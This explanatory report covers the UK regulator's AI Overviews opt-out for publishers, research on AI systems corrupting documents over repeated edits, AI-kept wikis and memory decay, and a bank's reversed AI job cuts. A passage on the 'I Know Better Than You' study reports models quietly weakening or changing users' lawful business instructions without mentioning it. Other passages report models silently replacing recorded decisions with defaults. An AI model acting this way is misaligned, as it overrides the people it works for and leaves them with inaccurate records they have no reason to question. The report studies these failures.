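The loss may be smaller than 10, because some people who would have used the link in the overview will click the ordinary result instead. Wilson-Beales makes this point about the new figures, which show how many clicks a site puts at risk by opting out but not how many it would lose. Southern reports that the website that withdrew to measure its clicks from AI features may have gained clicks on its ordinary listings. One site isn't enough evidence to tell how large that effect usually is.

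News sites could lose more by opting out, because Google sometimes puts Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside an overview. A search specialist quoted by Search Engine Journal thinks sites that opt out will probably lose their place there, though Google hasn't confirmed it.

Opting out looks more worthwhile for a site with information that nobody else has. If only one local paper reported on a council meeting and it opts out, Google may have nothing to write an overview from, and readers would have to open the article to find out what happened. This advantage may not last long, because the order covers only the paper's own pages, and Google can use another site's version once that site has rewritten the story.

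The control for individual pages should make such choices easier. From March, a newspaper could withdraw its investigations from Google's AI answers and leave its cinema listings in. The CMA expects more publishers to use the opt-out once they can choose page by page.

### The bargaining-power argument

The CMA acknowledges the concern that publishers may feel unable to opt out because overviews are so prominent, but it says the right to opt out strengthens their negotiating position. If Google wants to keep a publisher's articles in its AI answers, it now has to offer a reason to stay, such as more visitors or money. The CMA will watch whether publishers make more deals with Google, and says it may bring forward work on further measures if they can't get fair terms.

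Threatening to opt out gives a publisher bargaining power only if opting out would hurt Google. The pharmacists have almost none, since the overview is nearly as good without them. A large news organization has more, especially on subjects where few others do original reporting, and a group of publishers acting together would have even more. The CMA's argument is therefore plausible for some big publishers but weak for the small specialist sites that people mostly find through search.

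Google seems to think that the right to opt out has some value. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that publishers with new Google deals can't opt out. These deals may be the payment the CMA hoped for, but each publisher that signs one makes a mass withdrawal less likely, which weakens the position of those still negotiating.

David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google plans to send publishers just enough visitors that they stay without being paid. Publishers disagree about opting out, even within one company. Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail said in July that publishers should look to use their right to opt out, according to Press Gazette. In October his colleague Carly Steven, who runs the paper's ecommerce, said it still mattered to be where users are. Both positions make sense, since the paper might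 gain if other publishers opt out but lose visitors if it opts out itself.

Some critics think the order addresses the wrong problem. Cohen and Davies argue this in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026). Their submission to the CMA called for a mandatory licensing scheme, so that publishers would not have to rely on threatening to leave. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their work or demand a fee, but they argued that Google's much stronger bargaining position undermined that right. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) objected that the CMA's proposals leave the causes of Google's market power untouched. These objections are hard to dismiss, because a publisher that depends on visitors from Google is in the same weak position with or without an opt-out.

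### A separate crawler that websites could block

Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use one crawler for search and another for AI. A website could then block the AI crawler itself, as it can with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. At present, Googlebot fetches the page even if the publisher opts out, and the publisher has to trust Google to keep the page out of AI answers. Meredith, who then led the News Media Association, a trade body for British newspapers, told Digiday in *Google's forced AI opt out* that separate crawlers would be the "cleanest solution".

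The CMA accepted that separate crawlers would work about as well as the opt-out but concluded that they would cost more. Googlebot made up about half of all web crawling in May 2025. A second crawler on that scale would add load to the servers of every site it visited, which would be small for one site but large across all the sites in Google's index. Publishers replied that Google already runs several crawlers, but the CMA notes that the others are far smaller. Google's image crawler accounted for 3.3% of crawling, and its remaining crawlers together accounted for 4.3%.

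Separate crawlers wouldn't remove the need to trust Google either. Google could still pass a page from its search crawler to its AI systems, and the website owner, who sees only the crawlers' visits, wouldn't know. The CMA would have to inspect Google's internal systems whether Google used separate crawlers or a setting in Search Console. But separate crawlers would give publishers their own records of what each crawler fetched, which the setting can't.

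Whichever method a site uses to opt out, AI answers may leave out its work. Gemini already leaves out publishers that ask Google not to use their pages for it, though people can still find those publishers in ordinary search results.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025. One of its concerns was that publishers could not keep their content out of the two features, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI.

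The Commission is investigating whether Google acted anticompetitively. The CMA didn't have to settle that question before it imposed its rules, which helps explain why the UK had an order in place about eight months after it designated Google. CBINEWS suggests that the opt-out may help Google in the European case because it addresses one of the Commission's complaints. The opt-out doesn't address the complaint that a site gains little by using it.

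Publishers in France or Germany can already use the control, but only because Google chose to release it everywhere. The UK order would not stop Google from withdrawing the control for answers shown in the EU. The rule against retaliation also applies outside the UK. The CMA added it because a publisher might fear that opting out in the UK would lower its ranking in other countries.

### What changes for the person searching

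More prominent links would help people who already want to check an answer. Google says in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it has put more links inside its AI answers and added previews of the linked sites. But people rarely open the links in AI answers, so better design would have to increase clicks a great deal to make up for the visits that overviews prevent.

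If many good sites opt out, AI answers could get worse. Suppose only the pharmacists' page explains that ibuprofen is more likely to cause bleeding in people who have had a peptic ulcer. If that page opts out, a woman who once had an ulcer may read in the overview that she should take ibuprofen with food, with no sign that a warning is missing. The full page is still in the ordinary results below, but the overview makes her less likely to scroll down to it.

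The sites that opt out may also be better than those that stay. Publishers who pay reporters or pharmacists have more to gain from keeping their work out of free summaries than people who produce pages cheaply with AI. AI-written pages, which AI tools already cite fairly often, could then make up a larger share of the sources. Public bodies such as the NHS will presumably stay, so health answers may worsen less than answers about local news.

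Payment would avoid this problem, because a source could stay in the answers and still earn enough to keep publishing. The woman would notice no difference, but the page would still be there next year if she wanted to check it. Deals with individual companies, like the one the Financial Times announced with Google in February 2026, mostly suit publishers large enough to negotiate. Licensing rules covering every site could get the pharmacists paid too, but somebody would have to decide how much each page had contributed to an answer. Google and the CMA have already found it difficult to say which contributions are significant. Payment also can't replace the readers who correct mistakes on Wikipedia.

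The order lets websites opt out of AI Overviews, but users still have to choose the filter for plain links after each search. A permanent off switch would be a more direct way to get people to open sources. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people without overviews clicked more and were just as satisfied. A voluntary switch would have a smaller effect, since the people most likely to use it probably already prefer to read the sources. People who turned overviews off would also lose suggestions they hadn't thought to search for, such as paracetamol, unless they could easily turn overviews back on for a single question.

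## A test of AI systems that edit documents over many rounds

When an AI system edits a document, it may change facts that nobody asked it to touch. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when an AI system edits it many times and nobody checks the work. The paper's test, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and covers 52 professional fields and 19 models. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits.

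### How the test separates damage from requested changes

The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, paired every editing instruction with a second one that reverses it. They did this because comparing a document before and after a single edit would mix any damage with the changes the user wanted. One of their 310 test cases uses an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model has to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merge the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original ledger, so any difference is damage.

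The model carried out each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones, so it couldn't copy the original. Each test ran for ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs came up more than once. The documents were real ones from the web and were a few pages long. The model also received related files it didn't need, such as Hack Club's expense reimbursement policy.

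An ordinary text comparison would count harmless changes as damage, so the researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. It treats 200 grams and 0.2 kilograms of butter as the same amount and ignores the order of the ingredients, but it lowers the score if 200 grams becomes 800. To check the programs, the researchers deleted parts of documents and required that removing a quarter of a document cut its score by at least a quarter.

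A model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check how often models did something like this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. Models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, but in about one edit in six they had attempted only part. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

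Because every edit must be reversible, the test leaves out summaries and merged notes, where some loss is intended.

### The results for 19 models

The table gives the average scores, out of 100, for the three best models and for GPT 4o, an older model. The last column shows how many test runs had at least one round trip that lowered the document's score by ten points or more.

| | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden large loss |
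|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. The researchers measured losses in points on their own scales rather than as shares of the words, because one wrong digit in a recipe can matter more than a reworded paragraph.

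Laban and colleagues consider a model ready to work unsupervised in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields where most models reached that score, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 fields.

The researchers studied GPT 5.2 more closely and found that it did best on repetitive, highly structured documents and worse on ordinary prose. After one round trip, it averaged 97.3 in science and engineering but 89.9 in everyday fields such as recipes. Staff handbooks and meeting minutes are mostly prose, so they may be at more risk than the overall average suggests. However, the link between prose and lower scores was fairly weak and was measured in a single model.

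### A ledger that still adds up

Suppose the Hack Club ledger has 100 entries, and the model puts 15 travel bills into the events file when it splits the ledger. When it merges the files, it labels those bills as event costs. Every entry is still there with the right date and amount, so the total hasn't changed. But a treasurer who looks up what the club spent on travel will get a figure that is much too low, and nothing in the ledger will make her suspect an error.

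The next edit starts from the damaged ledger. If someone asks for the entries to be sorted by category again, even a perfect editor will put the 15 bills in the wrong file, because the original labels are gone.

Missing entries would be easier to notice than wrong ones, since the document gets shorter. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage in the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. The better models do less damage, but a reader is less likely to notice it.

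### How small losses add up

An average loss of about 1.4% per edit is enough to produce the main result. If each edit preserves 98.6% of what it receives, then after *n* edits the share left is:

0.986ⁿ

A steady rate of loss would leave 97.2% after two edits, 86.8% after ten and 75.4% after 20. The three best models averaged 95.1%, 81.8% and 75.2%, so they lost content faster than that at the start.

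The formula is also unreliable beyond 20 edits. In a longer experiment, GPT 5.4 scored about 73 after 20 edits. At the same rate of loss, it would have scored about 21 after 100 edits, but it scored 59. One likely reason is that the longer test added no new instructions, so the model kept repeating the same ones. In another experiment, GPT 5.4 scored 87 after 20 edits when it repeated a single pair of instructions, compared with 67 when the instructions varied. Someone who keeps asking for new kinds of changes could therefore lose more than the 100-edit result suggests.

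Sudden drops of ten points or more caused at least 80% of the damage with every model, so a typical document does not lose 1.4% at every step. Half of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs had no such drop in 20 edits. In the other half, these drops added up to an average of more than 50 points per document, although later edits sometimes recovered part of the loss. A person who tries an AI editor on a few documents may see nearly perfect results, stop checking, and miss a bad result soon after.

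### Longer documents, extra files and tools

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving GPT 5.4 shorter and longer versions of the same five documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on versions of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on versions of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after two edits but by 3.6 after 20, so a trial of only a few edits would miss most of the effect. *DocOps* (2026), a set of 210 tasks with files in their original formats, also found that AI agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of many steps.

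The unneeded files also did more harm as the number of edits grew. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 after 20. An organization that lets an AI system search a messy shared folder may therefore get worse edits than one that gives the system only the files it needs.

Four GPT models all did worse with tools than without them, by an average of about six points after 20 edits. The tools let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. The researchers had expected tools to help, because a model with tools can change one part of a file without writing out the rest again.

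In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, a commenter called simonw objected to this result. The models had no command for replacing a phrase or inserting a line, which simonw considers essential for avoiding risky rewrites of a whole file. They could have made such edits with Python code, but they more often rewrote the file. Even GPT 5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits. The objection is fair, and the experiment is weak evidence about well-designed editing software. However, a replace command helps most with small changes, so it would probably help less with splitting a ledger by category, which involves every entry.

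In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same three researchers acknowledge that their tools were not representative of commercial systems. They call DELEGATE-52 a stress test and write that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools, but they give no measurements of the reduction.

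### What newer models do

There don't seem to be any published DELEGATE-52 scores for models that came out after the test, but those models probably do better. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4.

In other tests, newer models still make unrequested changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to fix bugs for which the smallest possible repair was known. GPT-5.5, on a high reasoning setting, fixed 82% of them, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), leading models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed an average of 3.5 lines of code unnecessarily. Models with extra training on real developers' edits changed an average of 1.5, so such training may reduce the problem.

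Newer models may also alter the user's instructions. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that two companies had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it in 43% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, Gemini 4 Neon in 14%, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12%. The models were mostly writing new text, so the test doesn't measure damage to existing documents. But if a company files an altered draft as its record of the deal, anyone who looks it up later will find terms the two sides never agreed to.

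AI editors can also change too little. If a researcher corrects the number of patients in a study from 120 to 102, every sentence that depends on the old number has to change too. *EditPropBench* (2026) found that even the best AI editor missed about 30% of such statements when they were worded indirectly. When an editor misses one, the document contradicts itself, and a reader who sees only one of the conflicting statements may get the old fact.

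### Reviewers, version history and other safeguards

DELEGATE-52 has no human reviewer and no version history, so it measures damage that many workplaces could catch or reverse. A treasurer who kept the original ledger could restore it, but she would first have to notice the damage, and people often hand over work because they lack the time or knowledge to check it.

Laban and colleagues tested whether a second AI system could substitute for a human reviewer by asking GPT 5.4 to rate how well documents had kept their meaning. Among documents whose length had changed little, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the specialized programs. It also tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked much like the original, which are the ones where a reader most needs help.

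In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou recommends the automatic checks that programmers use on each other's code. The evidence that such checks help with other documents is weak. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) compared models that reviewed their own revisions with models that received feedback from a checker. The feedback reduced the share of files that were inconsistent with their sources or the project's rules by 7.5 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from zero to about 17 points. In one case, a repair reduced failed checks from three to two but increased wrong items from four to six, because the model had made later files agree with an incorrect earlier one.

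Restricting what an AI system may change gives stronger results. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had a model turn each request into a contract that lists which files the model may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages it must keep. Ordinary software then enforces the contract. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract might allow two changed lines and protect the author's name.

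Chen and colleagues planted faults in edits to scientific documents to see whether the software would stop them. In 180 trials without a contract, 132 faults ended up in the final document. In two sets of 180 trials with contracts, none did, and the systems completed 84% to 89% of the tasks. Git, a program that records versions of files and combines changes, let 123 faults through in another 180 trials and reported no conflict in 176 of those trials. People can use version history to recover an old document, but it doesn't flag errors in the new one.

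These trials used small models, short edits and faults the researchers had designed. A contract also can't catch a wrong number in a line the system has permission to change. That matters for tasks like those in DELEGATE-52, since a system that reorganizes a whole ledger needs permission to change nearly every line. The treasurer could still compare the total for each category before and after the edit, which would reveal the missing travel bills. A staff handbook has no totals to compare, so somebody would have to read the old and new versions side by side.

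## AI-kept wikis and what is lost when notes are rewritten

An AI-maintained wiki depends on edits that DELEGATE-52 leaves out, such as merging ten sets of meeting notes into one page. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, described such a wiki in *LLM Wiki*, a short text he posted in April 2026. He proposed that a language model do all the writing and upkeep while people choose the sources and ask the questions. A company could build its wiki from chat threads, meeting transcripts and customer calls.

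### How the wiki works

Karpathy keeps the source files in a folder that the model may read but never change. The model uses these files to write a separate set of linked pages, including summaries, comparisons, and pages about particular people or concepts. An instruction file specifies how the model should structure the pages and what it should do when a new source arrives.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy adds the minutes of a meeting about painkillers. The model summarizes them, updates its pages on ibuprofen, antidepressants and stomach bleeding, adds links between them, and logs the changes. One source may change 10 to 15 pages. When a pharmacist asks a question, the model reads an index, opens the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. A useful answer can become a new page. The model also checks the wiki periodically for contradictions, outdated claims and pages that no other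 page links to.

Most systems that answer questions from a person's files use retrieval-augmented generation. If a question depends on five documents, the system must find and combine the relevant passages every time somebody asks. In Karpathy's wiki, the model has already combined them, and a page may include a note that new meeting minutes contradict an old guideline.

Karpathy also argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, whereas a model can update 15 files at once without getting bored. This may be his best argument. It is hard to find anything in a neglected wiki, so the fair comparison is often between an AI-kept wiki and an out-of-date one.

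### Questions that need several documents

Karpathy reports no tests, but Ming, Li and colleagues at Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, tested a system based on his idea in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026). They used three sets of 500 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. For example, to tell which of two films had the older director, the system has to identify each film's director and then look up their birth dates. Links from the film pages to the directors' pages make this easier.

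The scores in the table, out of 100, measure how closely the wording of the answers matched the correct ones. In the second row, the same AI agent searched the original passages instead of wiki pages. In the third, it used a wiki without the system's automatic error correction, which Ming and colleagues call the Error Book.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 83.9 | 73.9 | 91.1 |
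| Original passages | 77.8 | 66.9 | 84.4 |
| Wiki without the Error Book | 80.1 | 69.9 | 87.7 |

The wiki raised scores by six or seven points on each set. This is good evidence for Karpathy's claim, because the same model wrote the answers and could keep searching with and without the wiki.

The wiki did slightly worse than the best rival system when the answer was in a single document. Ming and colleagues also tested it on 860 works by five Chinese prose writers. On questions that required at least four works, the wiki scored 55.4%, almost nine points more than the best rival. On questions about one work, it scored 76.0% and that rival scored 78.3%. The researchers attribute this to wiki pages condensing their sources and sometimes omitting small details. A pharmacist who needs a specific dose from a guideline should therefore open the guideline itself.

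Ming and colleagues built each wiki from a fixed collection of texts, so their results don't show how well a wiki would hold up through years of new minutes and changed decisions.

### Notes that got worse as the model updated them

A reader commenting under Karpathy's text asked how to keep the original nuance from disappearing as the model rewrites its pages. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in AI agents that keep notes on their past work. These agents consolidate records of many tasks into general lessons, which they use in later tasks.

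Many of the experiments used puzzles modeled on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to work out the rule that changes one colored grid into another. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 had to update its notes after every puzzle. The researchers varied what it could do to the notes, and compared the results with those from keeping the raw records of the puzzles and their solutions:

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
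|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. When the model could only add notes, accuracy rose by about 7 points, but when it also couldn't see the old notes, accuracy rose by another 20. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from old notes influencing new ones, so that one mistake leads to more. Letting the model delete notes also helped, presumably because it removed some of the bad ones. Even the best set of notes was less useful than the raw records, since the model lost some information the first time it summarized them.

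In another experiment, the researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then updated its notes on those puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of them. When it wrote notes on all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle.

Part of that drop may be chance, because GPT-5.4 might not have solved all 19 puzzles again even without notes. A larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a better estimate. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. That loss is still serious, but smaller than the 19-puzzle result suggests.

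The researchers also gave four other models full control of their notes, including the option to leave them unchanged. All four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, reached 80%, and fell to 68% by the 400th step. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, but its notes still helped, since it had scored only 40% without them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may keep better notes.

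These experiments give reason to worry about AI-kept wikis, but they didn't measure what such wikis lose. The notes were mostly lessons about how to do a task, while a company wiki also holds facts, dates and decisions, and only AI systems read the notes. Karpathy's wiki also keeps its sources, so the model could discard a bad page and rewrite it from the originals. The result for notes on all 19 puzzles suggests that rebuilding pages this way now and then might be safer than updating them indefinitely, though it would cost more.

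### How a record turns into a wrong rule

Zhang and colleagues trace the bad notes to three errors.

One mistake is grouping the wrong records together. When the model had to summarize after every eight puzzles, it often combined different types of puzzle into a single lesson, even though it could tell the types apart. When it could keep raw examples instead, it eventually collected examples of all six types, but only after 71 updates and 568 puzzles. The researchers conclude that having to summarize so soon caused the mistakes.

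The model also overgeneralized lessons by leaving out when they applied. In a simulated household, some tasks required the agent to put an object somewhere and others required it to clean the object first, and lessons from one kind of task misled it in the other. A single bad note could do a lot of harm. In a simulated online shop, one note encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought something, and its success rate rose when the researchers deleted that note.

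The model overfitted when it saw too narrow a range of examples and wrote notes that suited only those. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, it could still solve the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations of them.

All three errors could happen in the hospital's wiki, and the resulting pages would look like ordinary hospital rules. Suppose the minutes record that a patient who was on sertraline and had once had a peptic ulcer bled after taking ibuprofen. The model might group the case with notes on paracetamol because both drugs are painkillers. It might overgeneralize and write that patients on antidepressants should not take painkillers, which would rule out paracetamol for no reason. Or it might overfit to the case and warn only about patients with ulcers, leaving out elderly patients, who are also at higher risk.

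### Two thousand facts in three thousand characters

A summary can also be accurate and still omit the fact somebody needs. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about how strongly various compounds acted on their targets. They had it shorten the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then tested it on 20 of the facts. The model answered eight questions correctly and replied to the other 12 that it didn't have the information.

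Zahn and Chana ran this test only once, and with a sample of 20, the true loss could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even this range is probably too low. If the loss were 60%, the summary would have held 800 facts in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact, which isn't enough for a compound, a target and a number. In the same paper, four models recalled at most 5% of the facts after a 20-fold reduction.

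A wiki doesn't have to shrink its sources this much. Ming and colleagues' system turned one collection of 3,440 passages into 5,825 wiki pages and kept the originals as well. But even milder compression can lose a lot of information. When Zahn and Chana's four models cut the text by only half, recall ranged from 0% with GPT-5.4 to 80% with Claude Opus. The choice of model therefore seems to matter a good deal, although Zahn and Chana argue that the loss is inherent in the method.

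Another of their experiments is closer to what happens in an organization. They scattered 20 unusual decisions through a long conversation about a software project. For example, the program had to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three, because of an earlier failure. An AI system summarized the conversation, then summarized the result twice more, each time after further work. On average over five runs, 91% of the decisions survived the first summary, 62% the second and 46% the third.

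In this experiment, the model never reported that a decision was missing. It used the standard setting instead. A pharmacist can look up a fact when the system reports that it is missing, but she has no reason to look for a decision that the system has replaced with the usual practice without telling her.

Zahn and Chana were promoting their own alternative, a database that stores each fact as a separate entry. The database scored 100% in these tests, but the facts had tidy labels that suit a database. The reasons behind a hospital's painkiller rule would be harder to store that way.

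### When somebody else arranges the folders

People also look for documents without asking an AI system. Bergman, Beyth-Marom and colleagues asked Windows and Mac users how they found their own files (*Improved search engines and navigation preference in personal information management*, 2008). Users estimated that they clicked through folders 56% to 68% of the time and searched 4% to 15% of the time. They searched mainly when they had forgotten where a file was, and better search software made little difference.

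One reason may be that going to a familiar place takes less attention. In *The use of attention resources in navigation versus search*, Bergman, Tene-Rubinstein and Shalom (2012) read a list of words to 62 people and then had them find a file. Participants remembered more of the words after clicking through folders than after searching.

This habit works less well when people don't know the folders. In *The scalability of different file-sharing methods* (2020), 289 people looked for 1,557 files they had shared with others. They failed about twice as often when the files were in a common repository as when each person had saved a copy in their own collection. In that study, larger collections and heavier workloads made common repositories harder to use, and affected personal collections less. Earlier research found failure rates of 22% for common repositories and 13% for personal collections.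 It also found that people failed more than five times as often in shared folders others had created as in folders they had made themselves.

All of these studies predate AI systems that reorganize files. An AI system that rearranges a shared drive is like a colleague who does so, except that it could do it every night. But it could also name files more consistently and tell people where it had moved them. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can still find their files after an AI system reorganizes them.

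*Librarian Agents* (2026) tested how reorganizing files affects an AI system's ability to answer questions from them, using 435 questions and 49 collections of files. The system got 55.9% right with the original folders, 57.7% with the folder structure removed, and 51.7% with the files shuffled among the folders. These differences are small enough that chance might explain them, but removing the structure made the system read about 50% more text to find its way around. The system also had no habits for reorganization to disrupt, unlike a person who has opened the same folder every week for five years.

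Current products let users keep some control. According to The Drive AI, a company that sells file-management software, Gemini in Google Drive suggests folders for loose files, and the user can approve the whole batch and undo it later. *PaperRouter-Agent* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which files new research papers into the folders a person already has. It notes that people name folders after topics, conferences or their own plans, such as "To Read". Sorting everything by topic would break up the "To Read" folder, even though its owner knows what it is for. Given the research on finding files, adding to familiar folders seems safer than replacing them.

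### Keeping the originals

The simplest protection against a bad summary is to keep the original. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of ways to compress AI memory, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) explain that a system usually has to decide what to keep before anyone asks a question, so it will eventually drop something that a question depends on. A system that can retrieve the missing material therefore does better than an equally compact one that can't. They add that researchers have hardly ever measured the effects of compressing the same memory repeatedly.

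*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by storing every document whole, with its date and author, instead of summarizing it. If a pharmacist asks what the painkiller rule was in March 2024, the system searches only documents from that month or earlier. On a test of questions about an organization's records, it beat the best rival memory system by 8.0 points with one answering model and 13.1 with another. But it has to combine the documents again for each question, which Karpathy wanted to do only once.

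Keeping the originals protects readers only if someone opens them, and people rarely do that when they already have an answer. In Karpathy's setup, the model answers from its wiki pages, so a wrong page leads to a wrong answer even if the correct minutes are still on file.

### Recording where claims came from

Recording where each claim came from makes it easier to check a page against its sources. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes a system in which the source records can't change and software rejects any edit with a reference that doesn't lead to a real record. But the software can't detect a reference to a real record that doesn't support the claim, which is the fault that Yle's journalists found in AI answers about the news.

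A better example of what provenance can do is the template for such wikis that Saboia Moreira and Sweet developed at the University of Notre Dame (*Beyond Memory*, 2026). Each entry in the wiki's log names the person and the AI system responsible for it. Two researchers used the template while testing whether an AI system could answer 20 questions about manufacturers from the manufacturers' websites. The wiki recorded a score of 20 out of 20 for each of two companies.

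Then one of the researchers noticed that the system had credited an answer about another company to "prior knowledge" instead of the website. Because the wiki had kept the details of every run, the researcher could recheck the old answers. The software had counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as successful answers. The real scores were 14 and 12, and both rose to 18 after a repair. If the wiki had kept only the line "20 out of 20", the researchers would have had to rerun the experiments to discover the mistake.

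### Marking a claim as out of date

The Notre Dame wiki still contains the false scores because its users correct a claim by adding a new page and putting a note on the old page that points to it. Saboia Moreira and Sweet contrast this with LLM Wiki v2, another version of Karpathy's design, which replaces outdated claims with newer ones that it rates as more reliable. Replacing claims keeps pages shorter and clearer. But if the hospital once tried a stricter painkiller rule and dropped it, a pharmacist who sees only the current rule may propose the same failed change again.

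Zhang and colleagues' results complicate this advice, because GPT-5.4 did better when it could delete notes. An old claim that helps a person understand a decision may mislead an AI system that reads everything on the page. A wiki could move old claims to a linked history page, which the model would open only for questions about the past. Nobody seems to have tested that arrangement against deletion. Saboia Moreira and Sweet also acknowledge that they haven't compared their template with other tools, and their evidence is a few well-documented cases.

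### Finding errors automatically

Ming and colleagues' Error Book is a running list of the mistakes the model makes while it builds the wiki. After each batch of sources, ordinary software looks for faults such as links to missing pages, and a language model compares claims with their sources and looks for contradictions between pages. The system then works out the likely cause of each error and turns it into a rule for later batches, such as not adding a fact about a person unless the cited source supports it. It also repairs the affected pages, checks them again later, and closes the entry if the error is gone.

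Without the Error Book, scores on the three sets of questions were 3.4 to 4.0 points lower, a difference of more than half of what the wiki added over the original passages. But the test doesn't separate the benefit of repairing links from that of correcting facts. Depending on the collection, links to missing pages made up 29% to 64% of the errors the system detected, and badly formed references another 19% to 28%. Software can find both kinds reliably. The system relies on a language model's judgment to find false claims, and that judgment can be wrong in the same way as the page.

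Some users have a person resolve the most serious contradictions. A commenter on Karpathy's text describes a wiki that labels minor contradictions but, when it finds a serious one, stops taking in new sources until the commenter has resolved it by hand. This works well when one person knows the whole subject, but a hospital would need a pharmacist who remembers which of the two rules is right.

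## Firms that replace experienced staff with AI and lose what they knew

A company that uses AI to cut staff may dismiss the people who know which of two conflicting rules is right. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its workers' union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI "voice bot" that answered customers' calls. The following month it restored the 45 jobs and apologized.

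### Forty-five jobs at a bank

The bank introduced the voice bot in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist if necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports. Staff told their union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

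CBA then admitted to Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers conceded that they hadn't properly considered that calls would keep rising for several months. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

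On this evidence, the bank misjudged demand. It reversed the decision within weeks, too soon to find out whether it would miss what these people knew. Its own figure of 2,000 calls a week also looks like a weak reason for the cuts. Divided among 45 people, that is about nine calls a day each, which is not a full day's work unless the calls were very long. This is only a rough check, because the bot may also have shortened other calls.

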